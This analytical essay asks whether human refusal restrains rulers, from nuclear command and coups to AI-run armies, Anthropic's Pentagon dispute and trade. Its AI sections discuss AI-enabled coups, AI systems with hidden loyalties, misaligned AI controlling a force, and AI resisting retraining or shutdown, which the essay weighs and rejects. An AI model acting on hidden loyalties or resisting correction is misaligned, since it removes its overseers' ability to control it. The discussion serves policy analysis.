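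Opponents of requiring a second person to approve a launch raise practical and constitutional objections. A discussion group at the Washington think tank CSIS considered giving a say to cabinet members or congressional leaders, but some members feared this would delay the response to an attack and weaken deterrence. Knight-Boyle adds that the second person might be dead or unreachable, and that a defence secretary owes the job to the president. On the constitutional question, Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) reports that most legal experts give Congress power over how the military is structured and equipped, and the president power over tactical decisions, but that the line between these powers is not always clear.

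The argument about speed is strong for retaliation but weak for a first strike, when no missiles are on their way and the president can wait an hour. A law limited to first strikes would avoid most of the delay, although people might disagree about whether an attack was imminent. The objection that the defence secretary is a presidential appointee is also only partly convincing, because Schlesinger was Nixon's appointee and still reportedly tried to intervene. With a legal veto, he would not have had to rely on commanders choosing to call him.

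### Orders to strike abroad and at home

The chain of command is least likely to stop a nuclear attack abroad when the president's forces are already fighting the target and the president chooses a prepared plan. The order would look lawful to the crews, and the few senior officers who could question it would struggle to call it manifestly illegal. They would have a much stronger case against a sudden attack on a country that had done nothing. Even then, the president could keep looking for someone willing to pass the order on.

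An order to bomb an American city would meet far more resistance. The prepared plans presumably do not include such an attack, so planners would have to write a new plan and lawyers would have to review it. The president could not plausibly call the attack necessary or proportionate, and the officers who received the order might have families in the city. Most would probably refuse unless they were themselves part of a coup.

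Missile crews might be little help in stopping a leader, because they enter the number of a plan into a computer and may not know where the missiles will land. The refusal would have to come from planners and senior commanders, whom a determined president could replace beforehand. But a president who wanted to rule by threatening cities would need a willing chain of command for years, which would give officers time to learn what they were part of. Courts could not rule on a launch before the missiles landed, but they might rule on a standing threat. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let Trump send National Guard troops into Chicago over Illinois's objections.

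## Who could refuse an order in a force run by AI?

Nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. A would-be ruler has needed soldiers to occupy the capital, officials to run the government and the rest of the army to stand aside, and any of them could refuse. In March 1920 a brigade of irregular troops took Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp in power. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not give him money, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out. They did not, and the lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

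A few refusals are not enough to stop an order from being carried out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Chinese government imprisoned him, and other officers led the army in. As long as armies consist of people, a ruler cannot replace most of his troops the way he can replace one general.

If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need their consent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states, economies and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. In their account, people could lose their jobs, and with them the chance to refuse orders, without anyone planning a coup, because organisations that keep human workers lose out to those that replace them with cheaper and better machines. Rozenshtein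 (2025) applies a similar argument to the American presidency in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, saying that human limitations still constrained presidents each time their power grew in the past, and that AI eliminates those constraints.

### Whom would the machines obey?

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most capable AI.

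The simplest way for a leader to get a force that won't refuse his orders is to make its AI systems openly loyal to him. Soldiers in many countries swear loyalty to a constitution, but an AI system has whatever loyalty its makers give it. A president could have military AI built to obey him personally and describe this as ordinary discipline, since the armed forces are supposed to obey their commander-in-chief. Few people might notice the change if AI systems gradually replaced human officers as they retired.

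An AI system could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the government while actually serving someone who influenced how it was made.

The report's third route is exclusive access, where only a handful of people can use the best systems. They would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of planners, hackers and weapons designers, none of whom would leak or resign. They might not need to win over the existing army if they could build another. Steckler's doubts about AI takeovers apply here, because armed forces replace their equipment slowly and someone would have to manufacture the weapons. But a few thousand loyal machines in the capital might be enough for a coup if the human soldiers elsewhere hesitated.

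Davidson and his colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to oversee the leading projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these measures would again force a plotter to get other people's cooperation.

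### An army without independent judgement

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes an army as a network that breaks large orders into small ones. An order to take and hold an island becomes many instructions, such as steering a ship to certain coordinates or preparing a landing craft. This works only if people obey, because otherwise parts of the army would work against each other. But soldiers have a little room for judgement. They can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A corrupt commander therefore does not automatically control everyone below him.

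Machines are starting to replace people at the bottom of this network. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, replacing human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives an order to suppress the air defences in a sector and divides the work among a swarm by itself. Armed forces could then automate each higher level in turn, until a single human gave orders to a wholly automated force. Such a force would be extremely fast and well coordinated, and nothing in it would resist a corrupt order.

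The danger begins well before that point, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force. In an army of 10,000 drones, a plotter who needed just over half of them would have to win over 501 operators if each controlled ten drones, but only six if each controlled a thousand. Torges names three threats that could exploit such concentrated control: a foreign hacker, an insider planning a coup, and the AI itself, if its goals differ from those of the people it serves.

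He doubts that militaries will decline to build such a force. Machines do not tire or freeze, and once one country has automated its forces, its rivals may feel they have to follow. So he looks for safeguards in nuclear command, where a few people also control overwhelming force. The table lists his three groups of safeguards beside nuclear precedents.

| Safeguard | In a force run by AI | Nuclear precedent | Who would have to worry |
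|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Machines act only on orders they can authenticate | Launch codes and coded locks | Hackers and impostors |
| Containment | No one commander or machine can reach the whole force, and its parts do not share one weakness | Officers on a submarine can launch only that submarine's missiles | Hackers, disloyal officers, faulty AI |
| Soundness of command | Several parties must approve an attack, or those lower down can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | Thor missiles, which needed a British and an American key | The leader |

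Commanders have good reason to adopt integrity of command and containment, because both stop other people, or a faulty system, from taking control of the force from them. But soundness of command restricts commanders themselves, and Torges points out that they usually have to agree to it.

The nuclear record supports him on this. The coded locks on American weapons restrain everyone except the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's approval. Nuclear command is therefore a good model for protecting an AI force from hackers, but a much poorer one for protecting a country from the head of its government. Containment does not solve this problem either, because dividing the drones among ten generals limits each general but not the president, who commands all ten.

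Congress could refuse to fund an AI force that a single person could direct. It has no time to act during a nuclear launch, but it would have years to act while the Pentagon was buying an AI force. A president might even agree to this limit if he worried more about his successor than about his own freedom. Congress is much more likely to impose the limit, and a president to accept it, before the force exists than after.

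### One person in the loop

US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Modern War Institute article that cites the directive warns of a gap between the authority a commander formally holds and the authority a machine exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

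Closing that gap would make the machines obey their commander but would not give anyone the power to stop the commander. If one general personally approved every attack by an army of drones, there would be a human in the loop but nobody who could refuse the general's orders. The directive is also the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can change it.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) doubts that a human in the loop is enough to prevent mistakes. People who find the idea comforting tend to imagine Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly distrusted a computer's warning of American missiles because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only a handful. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day, and knows only what an AI system has reported about them, will seldom have such a specific reason for doubt.

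### Could the AI itself refuse?

If AI systems replace soldiers who might have refused an order, the systems could perhaps be trained to refuse it instead. Cotra proposes legally requiring AI companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train a model differently, and a third party would check that the company complied.

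A law-abiding machine would have some advantages over a law-abiding soldier. Its training could cover the law in detail, and it would have no family for a ruler to threaten. Testers could put it through thousands of simulated coups beforehand to see what it did, which nobody could have done with the civil servants of 1920.

But a machine at the bottom of the network may have too little information to recognise a crime. Steering a ship to certain coordinates is not illegal, and the person who gives the order can lie about the reason. A ruler's orders may also be legal. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws on its own, and an army of machines built to follow the law would probably have obeyed him.

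The machines might also be too much alike. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of ten officers, each of whom has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is less than 3 per cent. If ten copies of one AI model with the same chance of refusing took their place, and all the copies reached the same decision, the chance that they all obeyed would be 70 per cent. But a model that refused 99 per cent of the time would block the order more reliably than the ten officers. Whoever trained the model would in effect decide how likely the whole force was to refuse.

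Anthropic accepts the argument about cooperation in its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. Illegitimate grabs for power have historically needed the help of many people, it says, and replacing those people with AI might remove an important check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to institutions such as courts and elections, and is acting openly. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but Anthropic says in it that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, and an army might well want a specialised model.

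The constitution also gives very high priority to human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in something as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to stop people from shutting it down or retraining it. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

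Accepting shutdown makes an AI's refusal of illegitimate orders less effective. If an AI force will not fire on protesters, the ruler can switch it off, have it retrained and give the order again. A force that resisted retraining would be harder to misuse, but nobody could correct it if it wrongly decided that a lawful government was a tyranny. Anthropic favours accepting shutdown, which seems the safer choice while nobody can reliably check an AI's judgement. The AI's refusal would then only delay a ruler, much as an officer's objection only delays a president who can replace him.

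The delay could still be useful. Retraining and redeploying a force might take weeks, and courts, legislators or the remaining human soldiers could act in that time if they knew what was happening. They would have longer if retraining required the consent of someone outside the ruler's control, like a second launch key but for training. A court or parliament with the power to switch the force off could also act as a check, but a foreign enemy would want control of that switch too.

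### Could the supplier refuse?

The Pentagon buys its language models from private companies, which can refuse to sell them or restrict how the military uses them. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Other companies took over the work, and the programme grew into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir now supplies.

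Anthropic tried to restrict how the Pentagon could use its language model, Claude. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to several developers of language models, at first to give officers chatbots for administrative work. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, the Pentagon then wanted to use the models for command and control as well. Anthropic did not allow customers to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

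The government did much more than cancel a contract. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), it ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with the company, and labelled it a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems, for example because an enemy could tamper with them.

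Anthropic went to court in two places, with different results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in northern California, ruled in its favour. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the label "unlawful retaliation". Her order permanently blocked the government's measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

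A month later the federal appeals court in Washington decided a separate, narrower case the other way. It found "ample support" for the supply-chain label and upheld it, with one judge dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, summarises the decision as holding that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic was weighing its options at the last report, so the label appears to stand as of early December 2026.

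The courts disagreed about whether the government could punish Anthropic, but neither required the Pentagon to accept the company's terms, even though the armed forces had come to depend heavily on AI systems like Claude. Kane and Chaudhry think the war with Iran, in which Central Command used Claude, showed that AI is central to American warfighting. A supplier's refusal can stop a government only if no other company sells something as good, or if all of them refuse the same thing. Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and his colleagues recommend, protects a government from being captured by one of them, but it also gives a bad government more chances to find one that will cooperate.

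Still, Anthropic's refusal made public that the Pentagon wanted these limits removed, and it brought the matter before judges. An officer who objects inside a secret command system can rarely inform the public or get a court to hear the case.

### Could a company hold the monopoly?

A supplier with no serious competitor would have a real veto over the government, which would be alarming in another way. Cotra considers a case in which AI speeds up AI research so much that a company a few months ahead of its rivals soon has vastly more capable systems. Other companies' AI might then be useless for defending against those systems. "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude," she writes.

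The company could sell its AI to the army and the police. If that AI were loyal to the company or its chief executive, it would be as if the government were staffed by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent this, but Cotra thinks it would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, in addition to training AI to obey the law. The sales requirement would directly counter exclusive access, but it would also put very powerful systems on the market quickly, which might do more harm than good if some buyers wanted to build weapons.

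A reader named Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation of the AI companies was much more likely. The executive branch would then control what the most advanced models were trained to value and when they were released. This would prevent a company from holding the monopoly, but the head of government might hold it instead.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Heads of government play a part in more than half of that risk. Nonplus thinks the most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or that a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes in which a company's leader acts without a government add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could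 notice its growing power and stop it.

The Anthropic dispute fits that reasoning as things stand, since the government was able to cut the company off and the company could only sue. It is weaker evidence about Cotra's scenario, in which the government may never have seen the company's most powerful systems.

These estimates assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk from these routes at about 11 or 12 per cent. The author warns that the ranges are wide, and that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages. It makes sense that an alliance between a president and an AI company ranks high, because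 it would join the two parties best placed to refuse each other.

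## Why has no government used nuclear weapons to rule its own people?

A ruler with a loyal army, human or robotic, still has to make the public obey. Every nuclear-armed government could kill most of the people in a rebellious city with its nuclear weapons, yet none has tried to govern with them. Officers might refuse an order to use them, but the weapons would be a poor way to rule even if every officer complied.

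Threats against a population, like threats between states, work only when obeying makes the target safer. Suppose the police catch 30 per cent of rebels and wrongly arrest 2 per cent of everyone else. A resident who stays loyal lowers his risk by 28 percentage points. A nuclear bomb that killed 40 per cent of the city would kill loyal residents and rebels at the same rate, so loyalty would protect nobody. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, makes a similar argument. It finds that selective violence, which punishes people for what they have done, controls a population better than indiscriminate violence, which can drive people to join the rebels for protection. To be selective, a government needs to know who the rebels are. It learns this from informers and police files, and nuclear weapons do not help it identify anyone.

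Indiscriminate violence sometimes suppresses rebellion. In 1982 the Syrian army shelled the rebellious city of Hama and killed thousands of people, and the government faced no comparable uprising until 2011. The political scientist Jason Lyall (2009) found that insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery, relative to similar villages that were not shelled. A ruler might therefore frighten the rest of the country by destroying one city. But Syria and Russia used artillery, so their troops could enter the ruins immediately.

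A nuclear bomb would also destroy much that the ruler wants to keep. The Hiroshima bomb flattened about twelve square kilometres, and an area that size in a rebellious city would usually contain loyal people, barracks and government offices. A bomb that explodes near the ground also throws up radioactive dust, which the wind may carry to the ruler's supporters.

*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), a collection of case studies, mentions one minister who suggested using the bomb at home. In January 1960, opponents of President de Gaulle's policy on Algeria rose up in Algiers, then under French rule. The minister proposed, apparently half in jest, dropping France's first atomic device on them. Algiers was the seat of the French administration and full of people who had nothing to do with the revolt. France tested the device in the Sahara a few weeks later.

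### What repressive nuclear states did instead

South Africa's white government built six atomic bombs while it was trying to put down a mass movement against apartheid. It kept the bombs secret, so they could not frighten protesters, and relied instead on police, soldiers and detention without trial. Using a bomb on Soweto, the largest black township, could also have endangered Johannesburg, whose centre is only about 15 kilometres away.

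Other nuclear states also used ordinary force. Soviet soldiers shot more than twenty people during a strike in Novocherkassk in 1962. In February 1967 Chinese troops retook a newspaper building from radicals in Qinghai, the province where China developed its nuclear weapons. The troops killed 169 civilians, according to Sokolski and Tertrais. In 1989 the Chinese army cleared central Beijing with rifles and tanks, killing hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. North Korea's police state existed for decades before the country's first nuclear test and has changed little since.

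These governments did not need the bomb, so their cases are little evidence of what a ruler would do if ordinary force failed. Chechnya is a better test. Russia invaded the breakaway republic in 1994, bombarded its capital, Grozny, and killed thousands of civilians. Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads, but it lost the war and agreed to withdraw in August 1996. A nuclear attack would have gained it little, since the army had already wrecked Grozny without winning. It would also have struck land that Russia claimed as its own and people it considered its citizens.

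### Why gas and not the bomb?

Chemical weapons are also indiscriminate, and most people find them repugnant, but governments have used them on their own populations. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas and nerve agents on the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 people. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400. UN inspectors confirmed that the weapon was sarin but had no mandate to say who fired it. The United States and many other governments blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility.

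Indiscriminate killing cannot fully explain why rulers avoid nuclear weapons, since sarin also kills indiscriminately and Syria's government used it in Ghouta. The size of the harm seems to matter more. An army can gas one town or a few streets, and sarin disperses fairly quickly and leaves buildings standing. Ghouta is within about ten kilometres of central Damascus, so a bomb like the one that destroyed Hiroshima would have endangered the government's own districts. A government can also deny a gas attack, as Syria did, but nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else.

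Small nuclear weapons complicate this explanation. The smallest American warhead of the Cold War had a yield of 10 or 20 tons of TNT, so a government could confine a nuclear attack to one neighbourhood. It would still have to deal with the radiation, and conventional bombs would cause less outcry, as they would in a limited strike on another country. It is also hard to tell whether the restraint came from the nature of the weapon or from the ruler who had it. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so we do not know whether Saddam Hussein would have used a small one on the Kurds.

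Both attacks also hit places the government had lost. Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken Halabja, and rebels held Ghouta. When Iraq attacked Halabja, it was destroying thousands of Kurdish villages and killing or expelling their residents. Kalyvas's argument explains why a ruler who wants obedience would avoid indiscriminate weapons, but it doesn't apply when the ruler would rather kill people or drive them out.

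### Who has the bomb during a coup?

Nuclear weapons have mattered in several internal crises, mostly because rival leaders wanted control of them. On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. About 1,000 miles south, at Reggan in the Sahara, a team was preparing France's fourth nuclear test.

A document from the French atomic energy commission shows that the team had planned the test for 1 May or later, but on 23 April Paris ordered it for the 24th or as soon as possible afterwards. General Maurice Challe, one of the plotters, asked for a delay. According to the memoirs of the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe telephoned the test's commander, General Jean Thiry, and said, "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry hesitated, and some of the troops at the base sympathised with the plotters. An engineer drove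 the device's core to the test tower in his own small Citroën while a guarded convoy left with nothing on board. Thiry detonated the device at 6:05 on the morning of 25 April, about four hours after the generals had given up. It produced roughly one kiloton instead of the 6 to 18 the scientists had expected.

Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructs the episode in Sokolski and Tertrais, thinks that de Gaulle moved the test date mainly to show that he was still in charge, though the usual story is that France blew up the device to keep it from the rebels. He writes that fear of capture did influence Thiry, but that the device was never really at risk. The evidence about de Gaulle's motive comes largely from interviews with former officials three decades later. If the rebels had captured the device, they could have used it to bargain or to boast, but hardly as a weapon, because the machinery for assembling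 it was built into the test tower.

The evidence from China is weaker. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against his rivals in which young radicals called Red Guards attacked officials. Wang Enmao, who ran the western region of Xinjiang, reportedly threatened to seize the nuclear test base at Lop Nur unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. One chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais states the threat as fact and dates it to February 1967, while another says only that he "is believed" to have made an indirect threat around December 1966.

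The government's next steps are clearer. In March 1967 it put the army in charge of the main nuclear weapons factory. By 1969 the army had begun moving its central warhead store to the mountains of Shaanxi, deeper inside the country. Unrest around the factory may have been one reason, but China also feared a Soviet attack.

In January 1990 Soviet troops killed more than a hundred people while crushing protests in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan. At about the same time, Moscow was hurriedly flying nuclear weapons out of the republic. Nationalists reportedly tried to seize some of them. Nikolai Sokov, an arms control expert writing in Sokolski and Tertrais, repeats an unnamed participant's story that a bomber crew fired its cannon into the runway to scare off a crowd blocking take-off. A second source confirmed the outline to him, but he says much remains uncertain. The government then began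 withdrawing nuclear weapons from nearly all the non-Russian republics, because weapons kept in a rebellious province could be lost.

The best-documented loss of control came in August 1991, when senior officials tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. On 18 August they cut the communications at his holiday house in Crimea, and the next day an officer took Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase to Moscow. Gorbachev was without it for about 73 hours. The plotters included the defence minister, who had his own briefcase. Sokov thinks the minister's briefcase gained extra powers once the president was out of contact, but details of the system remain secret, and it is unclear whether the plotters could have launched missiles without a warning of attack.

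The plotters did raise the alert level of the nuclear forces. A submarine commander has said publicly that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert, and an unnamed airman told Sokov that crews in the Far East loaded nuclear bombs onto their aircraft. Sokov argues that the plotters could bypass any commanders who opposed them, but Tertrais, in the same book, writes that the heads of the strategic services cut the plotters off from the command system. On either account, the alert was probably a warning to the West. The plotters sent tanks to deal with the crowds in Moscow but never gave the order to crush the resistance at the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

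### Can the bomb damage self-government without being fired?

The Algiers putsch did affect how France is governed. In 1962 de Gaulle persuaded voters to elect the president directly. Tertrais writes that he did so partly because he thought a president needed the legitimacy of a direct election to have sole authority over nuclear weapons. Several political thinkers have argued that the bomb concentrates power in this way even if nobody uses it.

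George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) that expensive weapons favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. Almost any country could get rifles, but only an industrial state could build tanks and bombers. He expected two or three giant states to own the atomic bomb, tacitly agree not to use it on each other, and rule everyone else. He thought the bomb might rob the people they ruled "of all power to revolt".

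Orwell was right that the nuclear powers would not use the bomb on each other, but wrong that it would leave people unable to revolt. Crowds brought down communist governments across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later while it still had tens of thousands of warheads. Tanks could have stopped many of those crowds, as they did in Beijing in June 1989, so rulers' willingness to shoot mattered more than which weapons they owned.

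*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 forum post, applies similar reasoning to AI. It predicts obedient robot soldiers and says that states may also be able to identify and destroy dissenters cheaply. If so, AI would let rulers target their opponents selectively, which nuclear weapons cannot do. One commenter doubts that weapons decide how people are governed, since longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Another argues that rulers will still need legitimacy, because no number of robots can secure a mine against a hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or expel those people. This argument is less reassuring because Halabja showed that some rulers are willing to kill them.

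The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl was more concerned with who makes decisions about nuclear weapons. In 1953 he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) considered the main alternative to democracy, which he called guardianship: rule by an elite with superior knowledge and virtue, as in Plato's *Republic*. Nuclear policy is probably the best case for guardianship, because the decisions are complicated and mistakes could be terrible.

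Dahl rejected guardianship, or rule by experts, even for nuclear weapons. He argued that knowing about missiles does not qualify anyone to judge whether it would be right to destroy Soviet cities after American cities had been destroyed. Experts also make technical mistakes. For example, the United States put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to one. Guardians might also pursue their own interests, and the public could remove them only by revolution.

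He also gives an example of a choice that experts cannot settle. One strategy offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill nearly all Americans. Another makes war more likely, but a war would kill only about a quarter of them. Suppose the chance of war is 10 per cent under the first strategy and 30 per cent under the second. Expected deaths are then about 10 per cent of the population under the first and about 7.5 per cent under the second, so the second looks better on average, but it triples the chance of war. The choice depends on how people feel about the risk.

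This is a strong case against rule by experts, but it does not show that voters can control nuclear weapons. As van Buuren points out in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), a candidate who would never launch a nuclear weapon but wants to deter enemies has to sound like a candidate who would, so voters cannot tell them apart. Secrecy can also hide direct harm. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* says secrecy helped France expose thousands of civilians to radiation during its nuclear tests in Polynesia.

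Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who wrote *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), goes further, arguing that a country must choose between nuclear weapons and democracy. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she explains that war used to need the consent of both Congress and the people who fought it. Soldiers could withhold theirs, as 250,000 did when they deserted the Confederate army in the Civil War. A nuclear attack needs hardly any soldiers and leaves no time for Congress to vote. Scarry believes that losing its power over war has "infantilized" Congress in everything else.

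That last claim is doubtful. George Perkovich, reviewing a similar book by the historian Garry Wills for the Carnegie Endowment (2010), asks whether Pearl Harbor and the Cold War would have concentrated power in the president anyway. Britain also has nuclear weapons, yet a week after the Ghouta attack the House of Commons voted against joining military action in Syria, and the prime minister accepted the result.

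Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* objects that emergency powers are much older than the bomb, since the Roman Republic could appoint a temporary dictator. It also proposes taking the United States' land-based missiles off high alert as a partial remedy. The president would then have hours or days to consult others, because the submarines could still retaliate.

This remedy is also relevant to the political theorist Daniel Deudney's argument about "nuclear despotism", his term for the concentration of power over the bomb. According to van Buuren, Deudney's argument rests on the need to retaliate within minutes, so it does not cover a first strike. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to involve legislators or judges. India plans for delayed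 retaliation, which could in principle give more people a say. Van Buuren concludes that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic, but never fully so, because nobody can reverse a launch and many of the people it would kill live in other countries and have no vote.

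## Do rulers hold back because they need trade and workers, and would they still?

Foreigners may buy a nuclear-armed state's exports, and its own citizens pay its taxes. A ruler who destroyed either group would lose income. Even a ruler with no scruples and nobody to fear therefore has a reason to leave people alone, as long as he gains more from their work than he would from killing or robbing them.

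Suppose a state gains 10 a year from trading with a weaker neighbour. It could instead loot the neighbour once for 80, which would end the trade, or occupy it and collect 20 a year after paying for the garrison. Dividing a yearly income by the rate at which the ruler discounts the future gives its value today, which can then be compared with a single sum. At 5 per cent, 10 a year for ever is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200 today.

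| Choice | Gain | Value to a patient ruler (5%) | Value to an impatient ruler (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 10 a year | 200 | 50 |
| Loot | 80 once | 80 | 80 |
| Occupy | 20 a year | 400 | 100 |

The patient ruler prefers trading to looting, and the impatient one prefers looting. If conquest were free, both would gain most by occupying the neighbour. The patient ruler does better by trading only if conquest would cost him more than 200. Whether trade restrains him therefore depends on how much an occupier can collect and how much conquest costs.

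Trade gives a ruler more reason to avoid bombing a useful neighbour than to avoid threatening it. A ruler who could collect 20 a year by threat alone would not need a war or a garrison. However, the neighbour would know that the ruler would lose a customer by attacking, which makes the threat harder to believe.

### Angell's argument and the war of 1914

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. He was answering people who feared that Germany would invade Britain and take its trade. Angell reasoned that an invader could destroy that trade only by destroying the population, which was impractical and would deprive the invader of a market. If the invader confiscated property instead, the panic would spread through the banks to its own country and do more damage than the property was worth. The only sensible policy was to leave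 the wealth with its owners, so the conqueror would gain nothing. Angell wrote that annexing Alsace had not made any ordinary German richer.

Angell used bond prices as evidence. Belgium's 3 per cent government bonds sold at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors accepted a return of about 3.1 per cent from Belgium, which was nearly defenceless, but wanted 3.7 per cent from Germany, which had an army of two million. Angell admitted that Germany could end Belgium's independence, but he thought Belgian property would be safe and the country's wealth "would remain practically unchanged."

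After invading Belgium in August 1914, Germany demanded large payments, stripped machinery from factories and deported workers, so Angell was wrong about Belgian wealth. He may still have been right that the conqueror would not profit. The political scientist Peter Liberman, the best-known critic of Angell's view, counts Belgium in the First World War as a conquest that brought no significant reward.

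Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1914, so people often cite that year as proof that trade does not prevent war. World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* replies that Angell called war irrational, not impossible. That defends his economics but weakens trade as an explanation for restraint, because trade restrains only leaders who notice what they would lose and care about it more than what they are fighting for. In *The Economics of War and Conquest*, Jones (1915) thought a conqueror could gain something, but considerably less than the war would cost.

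Trade cannot explain why the United States spared the Soviet Union. By 1949 well under 1 per cent of American exports went there, and Washington was restricting even those. The United States also had almost no trade with North Vietnam, which it bombed for years without using a nuclear weapon.

### What Germany took from France

A modern conqueror can gain from conquest, contrary to Angell's claim that it gets nothing. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied the German occupations of both world wars, the French occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. Nationalists can bog down an occupation with strikes, sabotage and slow work, but Liberman found that they mostly do so when the occupier is not ruthless enough.

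France is the clearest example. After France's defeat in 1940, Germany charged it 400 million francs a day for occupation costs, far more than the occupation cost. The chief German negotiator told the French that with this money the Germans would "be able to buy the whole of France". Germany also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) gives the payments for each year.

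| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

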